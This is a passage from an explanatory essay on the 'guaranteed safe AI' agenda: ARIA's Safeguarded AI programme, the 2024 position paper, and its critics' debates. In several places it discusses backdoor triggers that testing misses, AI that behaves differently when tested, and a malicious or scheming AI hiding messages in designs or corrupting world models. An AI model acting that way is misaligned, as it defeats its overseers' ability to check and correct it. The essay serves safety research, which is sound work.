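ARIA then cancelled the next round of applications in areas such as energy and supply chains, though existing projects could finish. The reason was partly political, as ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to give people access to powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. ARIA explains on its programme page that the progress of frontier AI had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Once anyone can obtain a dangerous model, a verified product makes its own users safer but doesn't stop other people from running the model without a gatekeeper.

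### A new director and a new thesis

In spring 2026 Dalrymple became the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped to run it from the start, succeeded him as director. ARIA usually appoints directors for three years, and Dalrymple had served almost that long. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents the change as a normal part of how the agency works, so the change doesn't indicate what ARIA thought of his plan.

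In the second version of *Safeguarded AI*, in May, Ammann moved the £18 million from machine learning into tools. She also wrote that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme would instead try to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Even if some countries and companies don't put their AI behind gatekeepers, governments can still protect the systems that a dangerous AI, or a person using one, might attack. This approach is closer to Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to secure individual programs and machines than to Dalrymple's original hope for a shared norm.

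Ammann's statement about politics is separate from whether the mathematics works. Countries might fail to agree on a gatekeeper that works perfectly, or agree to use one with a poor world model. But the delay matters for Dalrymple's game because he assumed that players would accept ten years of restrictions, and the faster unrestricted AI improves, the more they give up by waiting.

The new thesis is still ambitious. Ammann wants a common mathematical foundation for describing software, machines and uncertain environments, but she acknowledges that it may be impractical to find an explicit proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. Her alternative is to train a second network to supply a certificate, such as the score in the battery example.

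Ammann also wants to redesign the software that stores and checks proofs, because it was designed for human users. In her version, many AI agents would work in parallel on their own copies of a shared database, and their proofs might be several orders of magnitude larger than any so far. The database could reject any new statement that lacked a valid proof. As AI takes over the search for proofs, people would concentrate on the specifications and assumptions, and other tools would help them find edge cases and hidden assumptions.

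She lists several open questions, including how much AI can help if it isn't well aligned, since people also rely on it to help write the specifications. She also asks whether it is reasonable to assume that frontier models will stay "reasonably steerable through 2030".

### Cybersecurity first

The case for starting with cybersecurity is that formal verification has already worked there. Between 2012 and 2017 DARPA, the American defence research agency, funded verified flight-control software, including software for a helicopter, and expert attackers couldn't break into it. Kathleen Fisher, who led that project, became ARIA's chief executive in early 2026.

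The difficulty was the amount of labor verification required. Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, notes that it took about 27 person-years to verify the 9,300 lines of seL4, the operating-system core that Russell and colleagues had cited in 2015. At that rate, roughly 340 lines per person per year, a program of a million lines would take almost 3,000 person-years. Meanwhile, AI had become very good at finding flaws in software. Ammann argues that finding and fixing flaws one at a time helps attackers about as much as defenders, who also need time to install each fix. A proof, by contrast, can rule out a whole class of flaws at once.

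Dalrymple's favourite example was a verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used private wires and now often send data over the internet, so software that provably secures those connections could protect a lot of older equipment. The firewall would also need a far simpler world model than a grid controller would.

ARIA invited proposals in 2026 for important software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and after each cycle an independent group tries to break what they have built. These attacks can expose a false assumption or a missing requirement.

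In late 2026 ARIA announced £22 million for eight projects, ranging from software to contain AI agents to protection for code on millions of Android devices. According to Innovate UK Business Connect, ARIA kept the call open to further teams until the end of October, offering £2.5 million to £3.5 million each. In August it had moved the programme into a broader research area called Trust Everything, Everywhere, without changing the programme's funding.

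Dalrymple's forecast about general-purpose models soon looked right, at least for software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported in October 2026 that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. Engineers can describe precisely how a processor executes such code, but they have no equally exact description of a hospital or an electricity market, so these proofs don't settle whether the same approach will work for the physical systems in Dalrymple's thesis.

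The programme is due to end in late 2027. Ammann has said that as the tools improve she wants to return to energy, transport and medical devices, but she hasn't decided whether to open another call for applications before then.

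## The 2024 position paper and the coalition behind it

Dalrymple developed his programme while working on a paper with researchers whose proposals resembled his own. The collaboration began in November 2023 at the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In their acknowledgements, Dalrymple and colleagues say a key cause of the paper was that he, Bengio, Russell and Tegmark recognised there how similar their research agendas were.

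### From Bletchley to Berkeley

Ben Goldhaber worked at FAR.AI, a Berkeley nonprofit that helps new approaches to AI safety get started. In *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he recalled talking to Dalrymple about how the agendas were converging. He thought a paper explaining what the agendas had in common and where they differed would bring more researchers into the field. Work on the paper included a series of workshops.

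Tegmark was also looking for allies. On 9 December, about five weeks after the summit, he ended a talk by inviting people to a table the next day to discuss provable safety or, "just more broadly, quantitative safety bounds". The position paper broadened the goal in the same way.

In February 2024 Bengio published his convergent safety bounds and Dalrymple published his programme thesis. FAR.AI held a workshop in Berkeley on 19 April, and its page *Guaranteed Safe AI Workshop* (2024) describes the position paper as the result. The paper appeared three weeks later, so drafting probably began well before the workshop.

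According to the same page, the scientists had "independently converged" on guaranteed safe AI. Goldhaber's wording in the interview, "almost independently or to some extent independently", is more accurate. Russell and Tegmark had recommended research on verification together in 2015, Omohundro had thanked Dalrymple for his help in 2023, and the versions of Bengio's and Dalrymple's proposals that the paper cites came out after Bletchley. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence for the idea than separate discoveries would be. Still, some of the authors started from very different problems. Szegedy wanted to automate mathematics, for instance, and Wing was concerned with fairness and privacy as well as safety.

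### Seventeen authors

Dalrymple and Joar Skalse, an Oxford researcher, led the drafting. The core authors were Bengio, Russell, Tegmark, Seshia, Omohundro and Szegedy. Goldhaber coordinated the project with Nora Ammann, who later took over ARIA's programme.

Seven other researchers co-wrote the paper. Alessandro Abate of Oxford and Clark Barrett of Stanford specialized in formal verification, and Ding Zhao of Carnegie Mellon worked on the safety of self-driving cars. Joseph Halpern of Cornell had developed formal theories of causation. Tan Zhi-Xuan and Joshua Tenenbaum of MIT studied how people think and how a machine might infer their goals. The seventh was Jeannette Wing of Columbia.

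Most of the authors worked at universities. The only AI company among their affiliations was Elon Musk's xAI, where Szegedy worked. Nobody signed as an employee of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta, so most of the companies that would have to change how they built AI had no part in deciding whether the alternative was practical. Dalrymple had wanted a position paper by famous researchers to get commitments from AI companies. He now had the famous researchers, but the paper didn't commit any company, including xAI, to anything.

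Ammann explained in the interview that the paper focuses on the components its authors' approaches share, and that the authors have different views on how to build them.

### The definition

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which depends on a safety specification, a world model and a verifier. The verifier must provide a formal proof, or a comparable assurance that others can audit, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

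Ammann said that the world model in the definition is best thought of as separate from the AI. Researchers also use the term for an AI's internal picture of how things work, and often argue about whether language models have one, so the two meanings are easy to confuse. The AI may be a network that nobody understands, with a very strange picture of the world or none at all, but the verifier uses the separate model, which people can inspect.

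Goldhaber gave the example of an AI that plans power infrastructure. The specification would set a tolerance, and the verifier would report something like a one-in-a-million chance that a plan exceeds it.

Suppose a power line overheats if it carries more than 100 megawatts. It supplies four factories, each of which has at most a 1% chance of suddenly drawing an extra 6 megawatts during the next hour. The specification allows at most a one in a million chance of overheating. If the factories surge independently of each other, the verifier reaches these results for three plans the AI might propose:

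| Planned load | What would overheat the line | Highest probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 MW | Nothing, since four surges bring it to 99 MW | 0 | Accept |
| 80 MW | All four factories surging | 1 in 100 million | Accept |
| 85 MW | Any three factories surging | About 4 in a million | Reject |

But the factories may not be independent. After a brief power cut, they might all restart their machines at once. If the engineers don't know how the surges are related, they can be sure only that the chance of all four factories surging together is at most 1%, the chance that a given factory surges. The risk they must assume for an 80-megawatt load is then 10,000 times the permitted level, so the verifier can approve only the 75-megawatt plan. The engineers might be able to use more of the line's capacity if they studied the factories and found evidence that the surges are unrelated.

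### Making room for every agenda

Tegmark and Omohundro wanted proofs that harm was physically impossible, while Bengio proposed a neural network whose estimates would improve with more computation. The core authors made the definition of guaranteed safe AI flexible because a strict one would have excluded some of their own work.

The guarantee can use one world model, a set of them or a probability distribution over them. A single model is enough for an ordinary engineering proof, such as Russell's air traffic example. Dalrymple's architecture uses a set, and Bengio's approach uses a posterior distribution.

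People can write the specification by hand, an AI can write it, or a machine can learn it from data, as in Russell's assistance games. It can include a utility function, though most specifications only forbid certain things, such as copying the AI to an outside computer. This makes it easier to include Russell, but his theorems show only that a person will be better off on average, so they would count as a safety guarantee only if the specification required nothing more.

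The biggest concession is on the strength of the guarantee. Ideally, the verifier proves that the specification always holds, as it does for the 75-megawatt plan. If that is impossible, it can prove an upper limit on the probability of a violation, as it does for the 80-megawatt plan. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" also accepts an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that the system or the estimate will approach the right result as data or computing power increases.

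An asymptotic guarantee can be much weaker. Suppose a computer estimates the risk of the 85-megawatt plan by simulating the hour many times, instead of calculating the risk directly. As the number of simulations grows, the fraction in which the line overheats will approach the true probability in the model. But if that probability is 4 in a million, there is about a 67% chance that 100,000 simulations will show no overheating at all. The estimated risk would then be zero, even though the plan's risk is four times the limit.

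In this simple case, statisticians know how quickly the estimate improves and can add a margin for error. With no failures in 100,000 runs, they could be 95% confident that the risk was below about 3 in 100,000, a bound too high to approve the plan. Bengio's network is harder to deal with because nobody knows how far its estimates are from the exact posterior at a given stage of training. A theorem that the estimates will eventually be right is not enough for an operator to decide whether to trust the current one.

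"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" makes clear that these guarantees differ in strength. But the name suggests the strongest kind, so anyone told that a system is "guaranteed safe" still has to ask which kind of guarantee it has.

### Ranking the options

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked, and use charts to compare the agendas. For world models, the lowest level is having no explicit model, which leaves all assumptions about the world hidden in the training data. Companies usually train chatbots this way. A trained simulator that nobody can interpret ranks slightly higher.

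The next level closely matches Bengio's proposal. A network generates many possible causal models, and people test whether it assigns enough probability to the ones that scientists have already published. A higher level uses models that human experts have checked in full, as Dalrymple wanted. A still higher level uses models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics, which is closest to what Tegmark and Omohundro had in mind.

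The top level also has no world model, in this case because the proof holds in every possible world. Such a proof might be feasible for a rule about the AI's own outputs, such as never sending a message that contains a certain password. A rule against overheating power lines can't be proved this way, because in some possible worlds the lines overheat whatever the AI does.

The ranking of verifiers runs from no quantitative guarantee, through tests and asymptotic estimates, to formal proofs, so Bengio's approach ranks below an ordinary proof on this scale too.

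However, a high rank doesn't make an agenda better overall, because the ranking is based on the assumption that each agenda succeeds. Engineers can use physics to calculate how hot a wire will get when it carries a certain current, but not to work out when a factory manager will switch on a furnace. A model checked by experts could include the manager's usual habits, and it might be the best model anyone can build. Similarly, Bengio's approach ranks lower partly because he wanted it to cover areas where nobody could check every model by hand.

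### The case against relying on tests

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that developers can run only a limited number of tests, that an AI may behave differently when tested, and that conditions may change afterwards. In the interview, Ammann added that someone may have planted a backdoor, a secret trigger that makes the system misbehave, and that a powerful AI may itself change the world so much that the tests no longer resemble the conditions it works in.

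Suppose the trigger is a sequence of six words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10^24 such sequences, so a developer who tries a billion at random has about one chance in a million billion of finding it. Real testers do better because they can look for suspicious patterns inside the network or in its training data. But if they find nothing, they still can't tell whether a trigger exists.

A verifier that checks each action doesn't need to find the trigger. If the secret words cause the AI to schedule 85 megawatts on the power line, the verifier rejects the plan just as it would if the AI had made a mistake. This works only for harm that the specification covers. If the AI's job is to write letters, and the trigger makes it write subtly misleading ones, the verifier needs a formal definition of "misleading".

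The other problem could arise if hundreds of electricity companies adopted the same AI trader. Tests on last year's prices would show how it behaves in a market where people do most of the trading. If it did most of the trading, prices would depend on its own decisions. A world model can include this effect, but only if its builders think of it. Proofs and tests both rely on assumptions about the future, though a proof at least requires someone to write the assumptions down where others can criticise them.

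Ammann compared AI today with the early days of bridge building. She said that about a quarter of bridges in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, whereas engineers can now say that a particular bridge has less than a one in a million chance of collapsing over the same period if the load stays below a certain weight. She wanted AI developers to be able to make similar statements. This is a reasonable ambition, but bridge engineers had good theories of steel and gravity, and many collapses to learn from. A capable AI, unlike a bridge, might also search for conditions that its designers forgot to consider.

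She also had a practical argument. Developers have to repeat many of their tests whenever they train a new model, but they can reuse a world model and a specification and improve them over time. The model of the power line would be as useful for checking next year's AI as this year's. Reuse would save less work with a model of a whole economy, because more capable AI might do things that the world model's builders never expected, and they would then have to extend it.

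### Is this the only way?

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues in its abstract that AI safety requires this approach and that the main alternatives are inadequate. Ammann claimed less in the interview. She began to say that a world model was the only way to get from testing to quantitative guarantees, then corrected herself and called it one of the ways. She and Goldhaber both wanted to keep using tests alongside it.

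Goldhaber also thought it might be easier to understand the world model inside an AI than to build a separate one. This would draw on interpretability research, which tries to work out how a trained network reaches its answers. He mentioned recent work by Jason Gross and others, who used explanations of how a network works to write formal proofs about its behaviour.

An explanation of how a network works can make a proof about it much shorter. Suppose a network has to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. A computer could prove the network right by trying all of the roughly 17 million possible inputs. But someone who knows how the network compares two numbers might prove the same thing from a few thousand comparisons. Goldhaber acknowledged that nobody knew whether this would work for more interesting questions about larger networks. If it did, the result might still fit the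 new definition, since engineers would be using the network's own world model instead of writing one.

The argument for necessity is strongest if "safe" means having a high-assurance quantitative guarantee. A developer can hardly give such a guarantee about an AI's effects on the outside world without some description of that world. But that definition doesn't settle whether society needs a guarantee for every powerful AI or could get by with several imperfect safeguards, because that depends on how much risk is acceptable.

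### Is the world too complicated to model?

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the model doesn't have to be complete, in reply to the obvious objection that nobody can describe the world accurately enough. They say it needs only enough detail for the specification and the setting in which the AI works, and it can represent whatever people don't know as uncertainty. For example, a model of the power line can ignore elections, and it doesn't have to predict which factory will cause a surge.

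They also give the lower bound (1 − ε)^n for a model with at most a probability ε of being wrong at each of n steps. The result depends heavily on how long the AI runs:

| Steps | Model wrong at most once in 10,000 steps | Model wrong at most once in a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 90% |

A controller that acts once a second takes 86,400 steps a day. Even with the better model, the guarantee that it stays safe for a full day would hold with only about 92% confidence. To reduce the daily risk from model errors to one in a million, ε would have to be about 1 in 86 billion. It's hard to see how anyone could establish such a figure from data. The formula therefore supports the authors' reply for short tasks and extremely accurate models, but much less so for an AI that runs a power grid for years.

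The formula is too pessimistic in that it treats every error in the model as a disaster. An error about the colour of a factory's roof, for example, won't make the line overheat. Engineers can also make errors rarer by widening the model. For instance, they could allow for surges of 8 megawatts instead of 6, although the line would then have to carry less power.

Monitoring can help too. Suppose monitors detect 99% of the model's errors in time for a backup controller to take over safely. Only one error in a hundred would then matter, which would reduce an ε of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million and raise the confidence over 10,000 steps from 37% to 99%. Dividing the work into shorter plans doesn't change the total by itself, since ten plans with about 90% confidence each give about 37% overall.

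In another respect the formula may be too optimistic, because ε has to limit the model's error rate in every situation the AI might bring about, and engineers will find it much easier to measure an average. If the model is wrong 10% of the time in one situation out of a thousand and perfect in all the others, its average error rate is 1 in 10,000. But an AI that searches for the most profitable plan might find that the unusual situation looks especially profitable because the model is wrong about it. If the AI stays there for 20 steps, the chance that the model is right throughout is only 12%.

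This could happen without malice from the AI, because planning with an imperfect model tends to favour plans that the model rates too highly. A model that assigns high uncertainty to unusual situations gives some protection, since the verifier will then reject most plans that lead to them. But its builders have to recognise which situations are unusual.

### Guarantees for people who don't trust each other

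Goldhaber and Ammann were also interested in what guarantees could do for politics. Ammann imagined a company announcing that it had built artificial general intelligence, had solved the safety problem and was about to deploy the system. Outsiders wouldn't know whether either claim was true, or whether the company had considered their interests. A rival government might not be willing to wait and hope for the best.

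The Cognitive Revolution's guests argued that if the company published its world model, specification and verifier, other countries and companies could see which harms the guarantee covered and how strong it was. They could then negotiate about the specification and help improve the model. Dalrymple's game between two AI developers also relied on each side being able to check what the other was doing.

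The company wouldn't have to reveal everything about its AI. Ammann compared this to car safety standards, which let people drive their cars in other countries but don't restrict a car's colour or most of its shape. She and Goldhaber thought companies might welcome a similar standard for AI, because they could show that their products were reliable while keeping many of their trade secrets.

Even so, a published proof alone couldn't show outsiders that the company was running the system it had verified, and not a faster one without the safeguards. Tegmark and Omohundro's hardware, which would not run unproved code, was one proposed solution. Publishing a world model could also be dangerous if it described, for example, exactly how to overload a national power grid.

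### What the revisions changed

Skalse posted the paper on 10 May 2024 and a revised version on 17 May. The two files are the same size to the nearest kilobyte, so the changes were probably small. A third version, posted on 8 July, contained several additions.

The abstract had described the world model as a mathematical account of how the AI affects the outside world. The revision added that the model must properly handle both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. In the power line example, the 1% chance of a surge is a Bayesian probability, while the unknown relationship between the factories is Knightian uncertainty. This change brought Dalrymple's main concern about probabilities into the summary of the whole family of approaches. A new footnote discussed initial conditions, the state of the world from which the model's predictions start.

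Dalrymple and colleagues also wrote that their three-part design was not new, citing 1961 work by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research. Newell and Simon's program, the General Problem Solver, was given a goal and a description of what each available action would change, and it looked for actions that would reduce the difference between the current situation and the goal. The descriptions of actions worked like a simple world model, and the goal worked like a specification. Weld and Etzioni's 1994 planner was even closer to the 2024 design because it also checked actions for harm. The 2024 paper mainly added the demand for a quantitative guarantee and the hope of getting one for AI far more capable than those programs.

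The July version also has an appendix on harm, which is difficult to define even in simple cases. Dalrymple's programme thesis had suggested limiting harm to people who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. Suppose two AIs each send enough power down a line to start a fire. If either had done nothing, the other would still have started it, so by this test neither AI is responsible. In his earlier work on causation, Halpern deals with cases like this by asking whether an action would have made a difference if some other facts had been held fixed. If we hold fixed that the second AI sent no power, the first one causes the fire. A safety specification can use such a definition, but whoever writes it still has to decide how well off people should be by default, so that the verifier can check whether an AI has left them worse off.

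## How critics and supporters have received the proposal

Most of the public debate about the position paper took place on LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum, where some of the paper's authors answered their critics. On LessWrong's *Guaranteed Safe AI* page, Andrew Dickson's critique has 135 points and 60 comments, while Joar Skalse's post of the paper has 67 points and 10 comments.

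### The first comments, May 2024

One reader of Skalse's post had seen no plausible case for a safety specification that was both achievable and sufficient. Dalrymple had proposed protecting boundaries, such as the one around a person's body. The reader thought this was achievable but insufficient, because it wouldn't distinguish good influences on a person's mind from bad ones. The reader asked what specification would let an AI radically change a person's ideas without letting it drive that person insane.

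Dalrymple, who apparently wrote the reply, conceded that until someone solves the full alignment problem, very capable AI should influence people's minds only through the effects of carrying out goals they have agreed on. This large concession rules out general-purpose chatbots. But rapid economic growth might not need them, because people could agree on a separate specification for each narrower job.

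Even when an engineering design meets its specification, a malicious AI might have hidden messages in the design's irrelevant details. Dalrymple hoped to prevent this by penalising unnecessary complexity during training, and wanted to fund an experiment on it by the end of 2025. A reader pointed out that an AI can also manipulate people by leaving things out. Such an experiment would support the label "We haven't yet found a way in which this is unsafe", which is much weaker than "guaranteed safe".

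The reader also expected paralysis, since an AI that must satisfy many possible specifications at once may be unable to do anything, or may lock the world into whichever path seems least harmful. Dalrymple agreed that the approach was most likely to fail by producing an AI that does nothing, but he thought people could still specify some valuable jobs. One example was installing solar panels with robots that don't harm animals, don't irreversibly affect existing structures, and talk to people only from a highly structured script. He admitted that such jobs might not be enough to end the acute risk period, which was the whole purpose of his 2022 architecture.

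A second forum thread was mainly about the world model. A sceptic thought that building an interpretable model as capable as the AI was probably "totally unworkable", even with vast amounts of AI labour. For example, an AI might write software, and the verifier would have to block any program that contains a hidden attack. The sceptic argued that the world model would probably need nearly as much intelligence as the AI to distinguish these programs from safe ones. Otherwise, the verifier would have to reject every program.

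A defender of the paper replied that the model has to predict only what matters for the specification, just as engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a certain size without modelling the climate. The sceptic answered that existing tools already handle bridges, and asked for an interesting case that only a new world model could handle. The defender suggested a detailed model of the human body, which could be used to check whether a drug designed by an AI was harmful. This is a good example of a use for a world model, but nobody had built such a model, so it didn't settle whether the plan was workable.

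They also disagreed about Bengio's proposal to keep many theories. The defender shared Bengio's worry that an ordinary network may learn the wrong pattern, such as telling day from night instead of one type of tank from another. The sceptic expected a group of ordinary networks to do about as well as Bengio's method, and asked how an AI that deferred to a million theories would ever do anything. The defender acknowledged that the benefits were speculative until someone had a concrete algorithm. Bengio and colleagues ran into the problem of inaction that year in their slot-machine game, where the most cautious guardrail blocked almost every action.

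### Dickson's critique and the replies

In August 2024, Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* criticised both the position paper and the earlier paper by Tegmark and Omohundro. Nobody has a proof that a drone can't hurt anyone, or that a DNA synthesiser can't make smallpox. Dickson argued that such proofs would be so valuable that several would already exist if they were remotely practical.

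Dickson first argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers had used a formal verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. They proved that bugs in the software wouldn't make it fail, but not that the rover would land safely, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the computer. He cited an analysis that attributed about 20% of the risk of failure to software. Since about half of all Mars missions had failed, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only to about 40%.

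Dickson also thought the position paper's supporters were promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied in a comment that this was inaccurate, because a specification can allow a small probability of harm. The paper clearly supports Martinez Suñe on this point. But a proved bound on probability still depends on a model, so the correction doesn't answer Dickson's main argument.

Nora Ammann tried to answer this criticism in January 2025 with *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She agreed that a guarantee is always about a model, but argued that the model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature itself. She called such a model a "sound overapproximation" because it allows everything that could really happen and perhaps some things that couldn't. The aircraft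 with a maximum speed are another example.

This shows that a useful model needn't be complete, but not how engineers could confirm that a model of something complicated is sound. Ammann's own example was a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that trained entirely in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest thing to simulate, but replacing it with three imaginary springs worked well enough for the robot to beat most people. As she acknowledged, nobody had proved a limit on the error the springs introduced, so the simulation wasn't known to be sound.

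### Viruses and missing data

Dickson's second argument was that the most worrying threats are too complex to model. To predict precisely what a new virus would do to someone, he said, a computer would have to simulate both the virus and the person's body for years. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, but in 2022 researchers were near the limit of what was possible when they simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell.

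One commenter objected that Tegmark and Omohundro had proposed something much narrower, a synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. Omohundro later explained, in a comment on Ammann's post, that a biological safety board would write a list of permitted sequences and the machine would make nothing else. Engineers would have to prove only that nobody could bypass the list, so they wouldn't need to simulate a body.

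This approach addresses Dickson's objection by leaving the biology to people, but it seriously restricts a research laboratory by limiting the machine to sequences that the board has already considered. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, proposed the exercise of writing a specification for a biology laboratory that would block unsafe outcomes without blocking the work of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who studies ways to alter wild species.

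Ammann wanted to go further and check new sequences. A virus has to enter a cell to infect it, so a computer could check every pairing of a protein the virus makes with a protein on the surface of human cells. If none of the pairs would let the virus in, the virus couldn't infect a person. For each pair, the computer would need to model only a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. The test would reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann accepted that it was too hard for current technology.

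Her proposal is a much better answer than simulating the whole body, but it covers only one kind of harm. Dickson had also mentioned that someone might use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a dangerous sequence directly into a cell's DNA, so a virus wouldn't have to get in by itself. A sequence might instead encode a poison, or a virus that attacks crops.

Misinformation was an even harder case. Dickson pointed out that a chatbot's developers can't know whether someone will put its answer in a political speech or email it to a stranger, and that a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context. Ammann conceded this case. She didn't consider guaranteed safe AI a promising way to build chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended to specify safety formally. She recommended the approach for well-understood systems such as electricity grids and supply chains.

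Dickson's third argument was that even a perfect model of the body would need data on the body's starting state. Google researchers had spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take more than a million petabytes. Ammann replied that only exact predictions require complete data. The aircraft proof again supports her, because it needs only a range for the starting distance. Her reply is less helpful when the outcome depends on a small detail, because a range wide enough to include every possible starting state may include some that lead to disaster.

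### Physics from the bottom up

In the LessWrong discussion of Dickson's post, Omohundro disputed Dickson's claim that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete formal rules. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that the known laws of particle physics and gravity cover everything in ordinary human experience. Engineers already had formal models of fluids, materials and circuits, and researchers had begun to write some of chemical physics in Lean.

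A commenter answered that people can know the fundamental laws of physics without knowing which approximations are safe. Engineers use different approximations for optical fibres and for friction, the commenter said, and often choose them by experiment. Someone who knew only quantum field theory, and had never seen water freeze, would have no idea what happens to it under high pressure. Another commenter argued that a computer with unlimited power could calculate the freezing point of water from the known laws, but said the two of them probably agreed about formal verification.

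The distinction between physical laws and engineering approximations matters for the argument that only proof can control a superintelligence. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted guarantees against anything that obeys the laws of physics. If engineers have to rely on approximations tested only in normal conditions, a clever adversary can look for abnormal conditions. Omohundro himself gave the example of a mechanical engineer's model of a steel beam, which may fail if an adversary has secretly changed how the factory makes the steel.

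Another reader had pointed out that a program might harm a database elsewhere on the internet through a series of ordinary requests that trigger an unknown bug. A proof that the program is harmless would have to account for that bug. Omohundro's strategy avoids this problem by proving properties of the database instead, but then every exposed database needs a proof, including those whose owners are unfamiliar with formal verification.

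### Whether AI would help in time

Dickson accepted that AI would get better at finding proofs, but his fourth argument was that it wouldn't help enough with the harder work of building models and gathering data. He treated artificial general intelligence as equivalent to a human expert, at least at first. Experts had already spent something like millions of hours on the relevant science without getting close, so he doubted that adding many more would be enough. He thought only superintelligence might succeed, and that it would come too late.

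Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human with a PhD by 2026, which he thought would "open the floodgates" for safety applications. Ammann noted that the best score on a standard set of formal mathematics problems had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. She also cited WorldCoder, an AI agent that writes a model of its environment as a computer program. She expected AI assistants to help experts write formal models much as they already helped programmers, but she didn't want to automate the work completely, because a mistaken or scheming AI could then corrupt the model.

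Dickson's last argument was that a proof about a physical machine is harder to check than a proof in mathematics. A customer might confirm that the proof is valid but have no way to know whether the DNA synthesiser in front of her is the one the proof describes. With a chatbot, she can't even see the machine. Dickson expected inspectors to need continuous access to the hardware and source code, which AI companies would be unlikely to allow.

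Ammann proposed using cryptography to tie a proof to a particular system, but agreed that people would also have to trust the hardware. Her proposal therefore depends on tamper-resistant devices like those Tegmark and Omohundro had posed as a challenge problem. Outsiders would have less to inspect, but they would still have to trust whoever makes the devices.

### A bet on an unpickable lock

Also in August 2024, *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, by Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro, advised people to prepare for future AI tools instead of building large systems with existing ones. They argued that a team might spend a year on a safe factory controller when in two years an AI could produce a verified one in an afternoon. Their fourteen project ideas included libraries of reusable specifications, translators between formal languages, and small networks of fully verified devices. They expected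 that an AI-powered attack on a power grid or the financial system would create a sudden demand for secure infrastructure, and they wanted to have plans ready.

In their optimistic scenario, people would adapt an openly available model in 2025 to write verified software, and the world's software vulnerabilities would "rapidly disappear". One commenter thought the whole plan would take at least five to ten years, even with an effort the size of the Manhattan Project. Omohundro replied that AI would do most of the work. He was less sure how people would respond, and suspected they wouldn't make big changes until AI had caused disasters.

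Another commenter, who had worked in cryptography, recalled that researchers had taken decades to define much simpler concepts formally. Omohundro suggested starting with precise rules for things like voting and prediction markets. The commenter thought that was more feasible but pointed out that a correctly implemented vote would not stop an AI from designing a biological weapon, and asked how a programme with such modest early goals could be an alternative to pausing AI development. Omohundro answered that the more ambitious protections needed this secure foundation first. He would have welcomed a pause but didn't think one could last.

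One of the fourteen projects was a mechanical lock that comes with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds, who worked at Anthropic, called this "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet that it wouldn't happen. Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 against $10,000. Their main terms were:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if there is no formally verified design that rules out mechanical picking, or if nobody has made at least three copies of the lock.
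- The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and lock-pickers must be able to study it in advance.
- Goldhaber wins at the end of 2027 if experts have made credible attempts to pick the lock and failed. A successful attempt wins the bet for Hatfield-Dodds.

The bet is a good test because it requires everything the critics doubted: a model of metal parts, a definition of "picking" and a real object that behaves like the model. One commenter immediately asked whether an electronic device shaped like a key, with adjustable cuts and pressure sensors, would count as a pick. At these odds, Goldhaber needed about a 9% chance of winning to break even. He later reported that his estimate had fallen below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had. The first deadline is the end of December 2026.

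### "Vaporware"

Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where the position paper was drafted and declined an offer to co-author it. He supported the research as one of several approaches, but considered the paper too enthusiastic about formal verification and too dismissive of other methods. He set out his case in an October 2024 talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, stressing that he liked formal verification and was speaking only for himself.

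According to Omohundro's written reply, the talk included three main objections: that nobody can reason formally about the weights of a large network, that reality is complicated and partly unknown, and that AI restricted to being a tool would be unstable and uncompetitive. Ammann and Omohundro largely accepted the first, but answered that they wanted to use a separate model to verify what the AI proposes to do, without having to verify the network itself. Omohundro answered the third by arguing that an AI that takes formal problems and returns solutions with proofs can solve anything people want solved.

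That answer assumes people can state their problems formally. A commenter on the August post had already called the approach almost certainly "cripplingly uncompetitive" if applied to every potentially dangerous use of AI. Another asked Ammann what fraction of economically valuable work it could cover. She had listed promising industries but gave no estimate, and this may be the most important question left unanswered in the replies. A safe controller for a power grid would be useful, but a company that wants an AI to negotiate contracts or manage staff will need something else.

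Ammann responded to the worry about hidden messages by suggesting requiring an AI to prove that its answer is the only correct one. If an AI can choose among 1,024 designs that all meet the specification, its choice can carry 10 bits of information, enough for about two letters. With the proof requirement, it can only give the one correct answer or refuse, which carries at most one bit. Few engineering problems have a single solution, though. An engineer could ask for the cheapest design and use a fixed rule to break ties, but proving that no cheaper design exists may be much harder than proving that one design is safe. Ammann therefore suggested limiting the amount of choice when requiring a unique answer was impractical.

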